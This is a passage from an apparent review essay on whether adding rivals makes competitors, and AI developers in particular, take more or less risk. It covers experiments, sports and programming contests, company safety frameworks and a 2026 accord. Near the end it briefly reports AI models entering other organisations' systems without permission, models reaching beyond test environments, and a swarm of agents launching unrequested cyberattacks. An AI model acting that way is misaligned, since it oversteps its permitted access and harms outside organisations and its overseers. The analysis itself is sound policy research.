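*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adapts this game for people. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. A safe move took the company forward one step, while an unsafe move took it forward one and a half steps and earned more money in that round. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The leader then won 100 units of laboratory money.

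A winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk when the maximum was 60 percent. Losers faced no risk of a setback, however unsafe they had been.

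The data supported neither of the two main predictions registered in advance. People were no more careful with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one. Their choices in a separate gambling task, which measured general willingness to take risks, also did not predict how unsafe they would be in the race.

The findings about rivalry came from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. The clearest finding was that people copied their opponent's unsafe behaviour. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

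The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, each additional step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant at the usual statistical threshold, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded each person's first move. When a participant had just made an unsafe move and the opponent a safe one, being further ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

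The results also fit the evolutionary theory poorly unless the theory allows for a lot of random behaviour. With standard settings, a version of the model for this game predicts that 98 percent of moves are unsafe at the 60 percent maximum and only 2 percent at the 90 percent maximum, but people behaved almost identically in those two treatments. The model came closest to their choices when its simulated players experimented often and were little influenced by which strategies earned more.

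Every race in the experiment had two players, so the results don't show how adding a third would affect behaviour. If people copy unsafe rivals, adding players would give each person more rivals to copy, but might make any one rival's behaviour less noticeable.

### Language models in larger races

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same two-player race to seven language models and compared the models' moves with the human participants' moves. They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the payoff rule from Han and colleagues' model for larger groups.

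In the two-player races, the models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, unsafe moves made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's moves, 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's and 83 percent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. People averaged 56 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to that, at 54 percent, but its pattern of moves differed from theirs. A computer analysis sorted the races into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while most of the models showed only a few.

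Only two models, both small OpenAI models, played the larger races without special instructions about their character. Each played against copies of itself, in ten races for every combination of group size and maximum risk.

| Players in the race | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Both models were most unsafe with four players, but Pham and colleagues don't interpret this as an effect of group size. The payoffs also changed with the number of players. Players share a fixed profit in each round, and each safe player pays a fixed cost, so if everyone is safe, each earns 0.33 units a round with three players but loses 0.20 with five. The instructions were also longer for larger groups, and the study had no two-player race with matching payoffs.

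The wording of the instructions affected the models' behaviour far more than the number of rivals did. Telling a model that the company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. The largest difference between group sizes was about 11 points. A model's behaviour in such a race therefore reflects its instructions more than any stable attitude to competition.

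The models may not always have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues gave detailed comprehension questions to another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of the questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race. More capable models would probably do better, but a low rate of unsafe moves is evidence of caution only if the model can work out what those moves do.

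### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests Polborn's prediction directly. The raffles have no catastrophe, the penalty in the box game is small and private, and the AI-race experiment with people keeps the number of players fixed. Pham and colleagues vary the number of players, but each player is endangered only by its own unsafe moves.

A direct test would have to put something valuable at risk for everyone. Each participant could start with $20 and choose a level of recklessness from 0 to 100. The probability that they all lost their $20 would rise with the highest level chosen in the group, reaching 50 percent at 100. If they kept their money, one of them would win an extra $2, and more reckless participants would be more likely to win it. The experimenter would run this with groups of two, three and ten.

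With α = 3, these stakes match the linear example. When the analysis accounts for large jumps as well as small increases, the best equilibrium is a level of about 13 for two players, with a 6.7 percent risk, and about 7 for ten players, with a 3.4 percent risk. But one careless person in a group of ten would be enough to raise the risk well above that of a cautious pair. The experiment would therefore need to record everyone's choices, not only the highest, to distinguish a failure of the dilution effect from a few people's mistakes.

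## Field data from sport and software contests

Competitors outside the laboratory have more practice and more at stake than most experimental subjects. Professional biathletes take more risk when rivals are close, as expected if competition encourages gambling. On TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, most people perform worse when they face more rivals, which looks more like the dilution effect. Competition can also make people try harder or think less clearly, which complicates both interpretations.

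### Skiing fast before the last shots

Biathlon combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. In the races that Gürtler and colleagues study, athletes ski five laps and stop after each of the first four to shoot at five targets. They ski a 150-metre penalty loop for each miss. An athlete who skis hard just before shooting gains time but arrives out of breath, which makes the targets harder to hit. All the athletes are on the course together and the first to finish wins, so they generally know who is near them.

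The data cover 130 World Cup races from the 2016/17 to 2021/22 seasons. Gürtler and colleagues measure risk by how fast each athlete skis the last stretch before the fourth and final shooting round, roughly the last quarter of the lap. They chose this lap because an athlete's position late in the race better predicts where they will finish, so tactics matter more.

Hurrying leads to more misses. Athletes who ski the last stretch one standard deviation faster miss about 6 percent more shots. In the men's mass-start race at the 2017 World Championships, one standard deviation was 2.9 seconds, and athletes missed an average of 0.63 of their last five shots. Skiing 2.9 seconds faster would therefore add about 0.04 misses.

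These figures suggest that hurrying saved time overall. A miss in that race added 20 to 30 seconds, so the extra misses would add only about one second on average, while the faster skiing saved almost three. This calculation, which isn't in the paper, leaves out any tiredness on the final lap. Hurrying may also cause more misses than estimated, because an athlete having a good day may both ski faster and shoot better. Still, the measure probably captures effort as well as risk. In Gürtler and colleagues' model, by contrast, extra speed doesn't change the average score.

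### Rivals within five seconds

Gürtler and colleagues count how many athletes are within five seconds of each competitor at the last timing point before the range. An athlete skis the last stretch 0.2 standard deviations faster with one rival close ahead than with none, or about 0.6 seconds in the 2017 race. One rival close behind makes a difference of only about 0.05 standard deviations.

Each additional rival ahead has a smaller effect. The second adds about 0.15 standard deviations and the third 0.10, while the fifth adds almost nothing. Gürtler and colleagues expected this because athletes already near their physical limit can't go much faster. Based on the combined estimates, even the first rival would cause only about one extra missed shot for every 125 athletes.

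Athletes also ski faster when their rivals are closer, according to a separate analysis of 28,147 pairings of athletes who were within 30 seconds and five places of each other. A competitor skis 0.018 standard deviations faster when the next athlete ahead is one second closer, and 0.007 standard deviations faster when the next athlete behind is one second closer. A rival five places ahead has about half the effect of the next athlete ahead, and rivals more than one place behind have almost no effect.

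Strong athletes might both ski fast and tend to race in close groups, which would create a misleading pattern. The analysis therefore includes fixed effects, which remove whatever stays constant within a group of observations. Fixed effects for each race remove differences in course and snow. Fixed effects for each athlete in each season remove differences in ability, so the analysis compares athletes with themselves in other races that season. It also adjusts for their current place, earlier lap times and earlier misses.

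Athletes might also ski faster near others because they can follow someone or shelter from the wind. Gürtler and colleagues checked this with sprint races, in which athletes start 30 seconds apart, so those near each other on the course may not be close in the standings. Nearby athletes had no detectable effect on speed in those races. In the main data, the effect of rivals close ahead was also about a quarter larger on the fourth lap than on the third, which simple pacing wouldn't explain.

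Athletes might also differ in how much they like risk. Gürtler and colleagues surveyed professional biathletes about this and received usable replies from 111, about a third of those they contacted, and could include 73 in the analysis. Among these 73, athletes who said they liked risk responded to close rivals no more strongly than the others did, and rivals ahead still made the group as a whole ski faster.

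The paper also reports that risk-loving athletes ski faster regardless of the competition, which would support its measure of risk. But that estimate is hard to interpret because each athlete answered the survey only once, so the fixed effects should already have removed any differences between athletes' attitudes.

### Close rivals and entrants

Gürtler and colleagues measure the effect of having more competitors within reach. The number of competitors in the race is fixed, at 30 in a mass start and 60 in a pursuit, so their results don't show what happens when more athletes enter.

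A close rival also changes what an athlete can gain. The World Cup pays the top 20 finishers in each race, so overtaking two people usually earns an athlete more than overtaking one. Athletes seem to respond to this, skiing about 0.08 standard deviations faster for every extra €1,000 they could gain by passing everyone within five seconds ahead of them. The money they could lose to athletes behind them has no clear effect.

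The biathlon results don't contradict the dilution effect, because that effect assumes an extra rival doesn't make the prize larger. They fit the theory in which competition encourages gambles, since a miss does an athlete no harm beyond the lost time. They would also fit a simpler explanation, that people push harder when they have more to gain.

Evidence from weightlifting is similarly ambiguous. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, study bench-press competitions, in which each lifter decides how heavy a weight to attempt. Pressure from rivals leads lifters to attempt heavier weights on average. But their simulations suggest that without the pressure, many lifters would choose lighter weights and still succeed less often. If so, pressure improves lifters' performance as well as leading them to take more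 risk.

### When chance sets the number of rivals

TopCoder's regular contests come closer to changing only the number of entrants. Several hundred programmers typically sign up for an event, and the company divides them into virtual rooms of at most 20. Everybody in the same division gets the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. A computer tests the solutions, and faster correct answers earn more points. Programmers compete mainly against the others in their room for places and sometimes cash.

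The rooms differ slightly in size because the number of coders rarely divides evenly by 20 and some people who sign up don't show up. Coders decide whether to take part before they know who will be in their room, so they can't avoid a crowded one. Since 2004, the company has also assigned them to rooms at random.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, compare rooms that worked on the same problem. Each of their 9,661 observations is one room's results on one of 645 problems. Each added competitor lowers the average score by about 5 points, from a typical average of 283, so going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by about 8 percent. In a raffle with a fixed prize, the same increase would lower each racer's spending by 24 percent, although scores needn't fall as fast as effort does.

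The estimated drop in a contest's best score is less than one point per added competitor, which is indistinguishable from no change. The chance that a newcomer will produce an excellent solution roughly makes up for the others doing slightly worse, as Ryvkin and Drugov's theory allows. A sponsor who needs one good program therefore loses little by admitting more people, even though most competitors do worse.

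Money doesn't seem to explain the drop in average scores. Only about a third of these contests offer cash, and the drop was just as large in the rest. Coders also care about their public ratings, which employers such as Google and Microsoft have used to find recruits, and many take losing personally. A larger room makes it harder to come first, so it could weaken the incentive to compete for prestige just as it does for cash. It might also make coders feel less rivalry with any one opponent, as in the N-effect, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

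### Problems with no standard solution

The effect of an added competitor depends on the kind of problem. About half of TopCoder's problems each draw on a single field of programming or mathematics and have a standard solution method. In one, coders had to calculate how many playing cards they would need to stack to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. The problem required knowledge of a well-known mathematical series, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct.

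Other problems combine several fields, so it is less clear how to begin. In one, coders had to use geometry, graph theory and other mathematics to calculate the probability that a basketball team would score, given how the defenders might interfere. Of the 338 coders who opened this problem, only 47 submitted a program that passed all the tests.

| Kind of problem | Change in average score per added competitor | Change in best score per added competitor |
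|---|---|---|
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically clear, but the gain of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors. It is safer to conclude that extra competitors lower the best score on routine problems and probably don't lower it on uncertain ones.

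An extra coder is more useful on an uncertain problem because they may try something nobody else has thought of. On a routine problem, everyone is likely to use the same method, so another attempt adds little. This explains the effect on the best score but not on the average score, which also falls less on uncertain problems. Boudreau and colleagues had no firm prediction about the average. They suggest that strong coders may be less sure of winning when nobody knows the best approach, and so keep trying instead of relaxing.

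Developing a new technology probably resembles the basketball problem more than the card bridge. If so, extra rivals may do relatively little to reduce each developer's effort. But a firm chooses how much money and time to invest over several years, whereas these coders could choose only how hard to concentrate for 75 minutes. Each room also held 15 to 20 people, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when an industry goes from two firms to three.

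### Stronger and weaker coders

Although the average score falls in larger rooms, some coders do better. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, examine 2,775 coders in 755 contests with cash prizes. They estimate that if a room grew from 17 people to 19, the least skilled coders would score about the same, most of the others would do worse, and roughly the top 5 percent would do better.

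The explanation is that a bigger room reduces some coders' chances of winning much more than others'. Suppose the most skilled person always wins. A coder who is better than 90 percent of the others wins about 19 percent of the time in a room of 17 but only 15 percent in a room of 19, which makes effort less worthwhile. For a coder better than 99 percent of the others, the chance of winning falls only from 85 to 83 percent. But the best of 18 rivals is likely to be stronger than the best of 16, so the favourite has to do better to stay ahead. The weakest coders are unlikely to win in either room, so they have no reason to change what they do.

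A 2008 paper by Terwiesch and Xu missed this exception, arguing that every competitor tries less hard as more enter. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (2017) corrects it, showing that some highly expert competitors may try harder because newcomers raise the best performance they can expect to face.

Average behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to a race whose outcome depends on the leaders. If the strongest developer responds to new rivals as the strongest coders do, it will speed up while the rest slow down. The same happens in a raffle when one racer values the prize much more than the others do.

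The size of the prize also matters. TopCoder sets prizes for each room, so a room of 20 competes for the same money as a room of 15. Boudreau and colleagues fitted a model to the scores and used it to simulate rooms of 14 to 25 people. With a fixed prize, the largest room's average score is 41 points lower than the smallest room's. If the prize grows in proportion to the number of people, the largest room's average is 113 points higher. The exact figures are uncertain because some of the simulated rooms are larger or smaller than any in the data. But the simulations show that a growing prize could easily hide or reverse dilution in a market that attracts more firms because it is becoming more valuable.

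### Trying as hard but making more mistakes

*Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2012) directly examines the behavior of more than 4,000 TopCoder programmers, including how long they worked on each problem and whether their programs contained logical errors. These measures are useful because a lower score doesn't prove that a programmer tried less hard.

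The coders who reacted worst to extra rivals were highly skilled but just below the very top. They made more errors of logic, but showed no sign of making less effort or taking more risks. Boudreau and colleagues compare this to how golfers often played unusually badly when paired with Tiger Woods at his peak. A small group of coders at the very top responded well to superstars, with some evidence of extra effort and no increase in errors.

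These near-top coders seem to have worked as hard as before but thought less clearly, so the dilution effect doesn't explain their lower scores. The difference matters for safety because a developer who eases off may have more time for precautions, while one who makes more mistakes under pressure could be more dangerous without choosing to take any risk.

### Crashes and crowding

The management scholar Henrich Greve describes a 2018 study by Piezunka and colleagues of which Formula One drivers collide with each other. It found that drivers of similar age collide especially often when they also have similar status, or when the stakes are high, such as when both are near the top of the championship and the season is almost over.

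This suggests that accidents depend on who the rivals are as well as how many there are. Adding a slow car might have little effect on the leaders, while adding a driver who is their equal could lead to more collisions. But equal drivers may also spend more of the race side by side, which gives them more chances to collide, so researchers counting crashes have to separate this effect from that of rivalry.

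Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) count rivals more directly in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, a study of drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. One of their measures, "crowding from below", is the number of competitors capable of overtaking a given driver, which is close to what Gürtler and colleagues measure in biathlon. Boudreau and colleagues (2011) point out that the NASCAR research doesn't use random changes in competition, a weakness it shares with the biathlon study. A driver with many rivals close behind may differ from one with a comfortable lead in other ways, such as having a slower car.

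The problem is worse when competitors can choose their rivals. In World Cup cross-country sprints, qualifiers take turns choosing which of five quarterfinals to enter. Lunander (2022) notes that an early quarterfinal leaves more time to recover before the final. His model predicts that the best skiers will choose the early heats despite expecting tougher opponents there. Anybody who compared the heats might conclude that tough opponents make people ski faster, when fast skiers had chosen to race each other.

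Firms choose their rivals in much the same way. A promising market attracts more companies, larger investments and perhaps bolder managers, so firms in a crowded industry may take more risks than firms in a less crowded one even if the number of firms has no effect. TopCoder assigns competitors to rooms at random, which avoids most of this problem, so its data are better evidence about the effect of the number of competitors than any of the sports data.

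### Which results fit dilution

The drop in average scores on TopCoder is the clearest sign of dilution in these studies, although errors under pressure explain at least part of it. The drop may also reflect reduced effort rather than less willingness to take a dangerous risk. In the biathlon results, which do concern risk, athletes with rivals close ahead accept a slightly greater chance of missing, the opposite of what dilution would predict. Similarly, players in the box experiment opened more boxes when they had more opponents and the highest score won.

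In all these contests, one competitor's failure helps some of the others. A missed shot or a faulty program lets rivals move up the ranking, and a collision that puts two drivers out of a race moves everyone behind them up. A shared catastrophe would benefit nobody, and no study of these contests shows whether competitors facing one would become more careful as their number grew.

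## The AI industry: how many racers, and how they respond to one another

AI developers, unlike biathletes and programmers, say that an accident in their race could harm everyone. Their industry might therefore show whether adding rivals makes racers more careful when the danger is shared. But it is hard to count the racers, and much of the evidence about how they respond to one another comes from the companies themselves.

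### Counting the developers

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the other five, which compete chiefly by building AI models. Gan assumes three frontier labs in the calculations, following the AI Futures Project's scenario. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

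These counts differ because they serve different purposes. Anyone worried that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon should count every developer whose model is good enough to help, even if it is far behind the best one. But to study how strongly a rival's presence affects the leader, the count should include only developers with a realistic chance of overtaking it.

By the second standard, the field has grown since 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and no rival clearly beat it for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus caught up in March 2024. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on several tests. The leader has also changed. In September 2026, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI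 "at its own game" (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf, 2026).

### How many of them could win

Whether a developer a year behind still counts as a racer depends on how much a year's lead is worth. Gan's contest rule makes this easy to calculate. The table covers five developers that will reach the same milestone three months apart, so the last arrives a year after the first. It gives each developer's chance of winning the commercial prize and the effective number of racers (1 divided by the sum of the squared chances). The arrival dates are invented, and the calculation isn't in Gan's paper.

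| Value of a month's lead | First developer's chance | Last developer's chance | Effective number of racers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main figure | 30% | 12% | 4.6 |
| Twice as decisive | 41% | 7% | 3.7 |
| Five times as decisive | 68% | 1% | 1.9 |

The same five companies amount to almost five racers in the first row and fewer than two in the last. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. A short lead would be less valuable if customers switched easily between models, and more valuable if an AI could greatly speed up the development of its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If so, the effective number of racers could fall while the number of companies stays the same.

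Governments tend to see the AI race as one between only the United States and China. According to Newsday, President Donald Trump put off signing an executive order on AI in 2026 because he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed less than two weeks later lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers can decline. Amodei likewise rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

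An American AI company can compete with other American companies while also being part of a national race against China. Adding a sixth American developer would slightly reduce each American company's chance of leading the market, but it wouldn't reduce the country's chance of beating China and might increase it. A government that cares mainly about the national race would have at least as much reason to hurry, however crowded the domestic market became.

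### Who sets the pace

In Polborn's model, the most eager racer sets the level of risk for everybody, so it would be useful to know which developer that is. The company in the lead may not be the most eager one. It may be ahead because it takes more risks or because it has better researchers, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to pull others toward safer practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company's account of its own restraint is weak evidence, though, and even if true, it wouldn't show whether rivals slowed down in response.

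Gan's model suggests that rivals might not follow when one lab slows down slightly. The slowdown makes each rival more likely to win, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down too. But if a rival's chance of winning was well below 50 percent, a little extra speed now adds more to that chance than it did before, which is a reason to speed up. For equal labs, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times the business that every lab keeps, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize meets this condition. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the business, and with five, more than 15 times. A slight slowdown by one lab is therefore less likely to spread when there are more labs.

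With three labs and Gan's usual numbers, the two effects cancel for small changes, but a drastic slowdown by one lab does influence the others somewhat. If one lab cuts its research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for the three together, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three made the same cut, the risk would fall to 6 percent.

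The leaders have also asked for limits on everyone. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on how fast to advance, and in November he called for legal speed limits. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably to the first essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

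Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is in the lead. Gan's model gives some grounds for suspicion, because a rule that delays everyone equally preserves the leader's head start. But by Karpf's account, Altman and Musk welcomed the idea even though they had no lead to protect. As in the raffle, a limit on everyone can leave every racer better off, including those behind.

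### Speeding up because of a rival

In the clearest cases, AI companies have reacted to rivals by speeding up. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that a Google presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI. This is unusually direct evidence because it concerns willingness to take risks, not only effort.

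After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman called the new competitor invigorating and promised that "we will pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a code red. This mostly moved staff from advertising and other projects to improving ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of extra effort than of extra danger.

Rivalry may also have shortened safety tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. Shorter tests aren't always worse, though, and faster automated testing could explain part of the change.

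Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but delayed its release, which would have pushed the frontier forward, and kept the model for safety research. Other companies then advanced the frontier themselves, and in March 2023 Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

These cases show that developers watch one another closely, but they don't show that an additional rival makes anyone more reckless. Nobody knows what Google would have done if three companies had launched chatbots that November instead of one. The record is also skewed, because a company that rushes out a product makes news, while one that keeps to its schedule after a rival's launch usually doesn't.

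Amodei describes the opposite reaction, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects among customers and in the media.

If this is right, a reputation for care wins developers part of the prize, an effect the race models leave out. But dilution could also weaken the incentive to build that reputation. If companies compete for cautious recruits the way buyers compete in the raffle, each has less reason to spend on its reputation, as well as on speed, when more companies join. More rivals would then improve safety only if they weakened the incentive to be reckless more than the incentive to be careful.

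### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have written their responses to rivals into their safety frameworks, the documents describing the precautions they will take as their models become more capable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it has confirmed what happened, judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, says publicly what it is doing, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

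Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced the policy and dropped its promise to stop training a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to TIME, the new policy committed Anthropic to a delay only if its leaders thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

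Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 doesn't allow the company to weaken safeguards in response to a specific rival, but it says that one developer's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. One criterion in Meta's framework from the same month is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that competing products already pose may count for less.

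The reasoning behind these provisions matches Polborn's model, in which a racer that catches up with a more reckless one adds no danger. This reasoning is most convincing for misuse, because if a terrorist can already get instructions from one company's model, a second model that gives the same instructions makes less difference. It is much weaker for accidents, because if each company's system could escape its developer's control independently, a second poorly guarded system would add its own danger. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could block a change in that case, if applied strictly.

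Rivals can also use a provision of this kind to predict how a company will respond to them. A company that knows its competitors will follow if it weakens its safeguards can expect to gain less from doing so, which might discourage it from going first. But a company that expects the others to find a reason to weaken theirs may decide not to wait. OpenAI's demand for public confirmation helps with this problem, since suspicion about a rival isn't enough to justify weakening safeguards.

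### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads or other senior executives of the six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that the two-page document uses "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outsider should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports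 from everyone involved and make sure the company addresses their findings.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and said that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies may develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The news site Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

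Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, and still gains as much from arriving early. The audits might lead labs to do more safety work, but in Gan's model the labs respond by going faster. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would use all the rest for capability research, raising that share from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

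The result is similar if audits instead make safety research more productive. In the cases Gan calculates with higher productivity, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. The accord could therefore make the race considerably safer in the model without slowing it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had already defended the accord against the complaint that it does too little. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he says it is meant as a start that the whole industry could accept, not as the only thing the companies ever do. Amodei suggests in his essays how it might lead to more. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with an employee's access, which he calls the key step in verifying any promise about pace. He credits the accord with advocating similar steps. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the general idea, because its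 firms are more willing to stop when they can quickly see that a rival has stopped. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so rivals may learn little from them.

The audits might also delay a company directly if an auditor finds a serious fault and the board insists on repairing it before release. Gan's model doesn't include this effect. In its main calibration with three labs, losing a month reduces a lab's expected earnings by about 2.75 percent. A responsible board might accept that loss, but without penalties, it would also have a reason to decide that the fault was minor.

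Competitors could use the regular meetings to discuss how fast to move, but agreeing to slow down together may break antitrust law. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Which model fits best

Several companies sell competing AI models, and a company that loses the lead keeps developing. So far, this looks more like the races in Polborn's and Gan's models than the one described by Armstrong and colleagues, which ends with the first success. That could change if self-improving AI lets one developer pull permanently ahead.

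Each AI developer seems to have its own accidents, which suggests that adding developers adds chances for something to go wrong. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, while Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. These incidents were alike, so the companies' methods may share a weakness, and the others could learn from a problem found at one. Amodei draws this lesson from a more serious case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own.

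Developers also compete for some of the same resources. The recruits in Amodei's story had offers from several companies, so a new developer would probably take some skilled people from the others, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The newcomer might also bring new money and train new staff, so it is unrealistic to assume a completely fixed pool of resources.

These facts best fit Gan's version in which every lab adds its own hazard. In that version, adding labs can slow each one slightly while still raising the total danger. The evidence about accidents is the weakest part of the comparison, because minor incidents may be a poor guide to how a catastrophe would start.

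### Why the industry's history can't isolate the number of racers

The number of developers near the frontier rose after 2023, and AI development became faster and probably more dangerous. The prize was growing at the same time, so the extra developers may not have been responsible. According to Karpf, Anthropic has been telling investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. A growing prize can hide the dilution effect, as the TopCoder simulations showed.

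The same could happen in a race with a shared catastrophe. In Polborn's linear example with α = 1, two racers with an eagerness of 0.1 run a 2.3 percent risk of catastrophe. If three more joined and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 1.5 percent. If everyone's eagerness also tripled to 0.3, the risk would rise to 4.3 percent. Someone who saw only the number of racers and the final risk would think the extra racers had made the race more dangerous, when they had held the risk down.

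The technology changed too. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. A company that took few precautions that year may have done so because its model was weak, not because it had few rivals. The supply of computing power also grew, which let new developers enter and existing ones train more capable systems.

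A better test would need a developer to enter or leave the race for reasons unrelated to the value of AI, much as chance decides how many programmers share a room on TopCoder. If a court case over an unrelated matter closed one of five leading developers, researchers could compare how long the other four tested their models before and after the closure. But the survivors might hire the closed company's staff and win its customers, which would change their resources and the prize they compete for, as well as the number of competitors.

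## What merging, splitting or adding developers would do

No event has yet isolated the effect of adding an AI developer, so proposals to change the number of developers rest mostly on models. The models disagree about most changes, but in all the main models a single developer takes far less risk than several. This makes one big project look attractive, but the models leave out its main drawback, which is the power it would give to whoever ran it.

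### Mergers and splits

If mergers turned three equal developers into two, the risk of catastrophe would rise from 6.1 to 6.7 percent in the linear example from Polborn's model (with α = 3 and π = 0.1), but fall from 75 to 53 percent in Gan's main calibration. One more merger would leave a single developer with no rival to beat. That developer would take no risk in Polborn's model, while Gan's formula gives a 6 percent risk of catastrophe, the same as for several labs under a common rule.

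The models give different results for a merger that reduces three labs to two because it changes different incentives in each. In Polborn's model, the merger mainly makes a small push more rewarding, while in Gan's it makes each lab bear more of the hazard it creates. If each lab in Gan's model instead has a fixed hazard of its own, the merger still lowers the risk, to about 56 percent.

Both calculations assume that the remaining developers are equal, but a merged company would usually be stronger than the others. Polborn's paper doesn't calculate how this would change the risk in his model, and the effect depends on how strong the merged company is. Suppose two of three equal firms merge, and the new company wins two-thirds of the time when everyone is equally reckless. The third firm still wins a third of the time, so it is as tempted to push as before, and the lowest risk that can last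 stays at 6.1 percent. That risk rises to 6.7 percent only if the smaller firm catches up. If two of five equal firms merge, the new company's chance of winning rises from 20 to 40 percent. A small push counts most near even odds, so the formula for small pushes gives a risk of 6.5 percent, up from 4.5.

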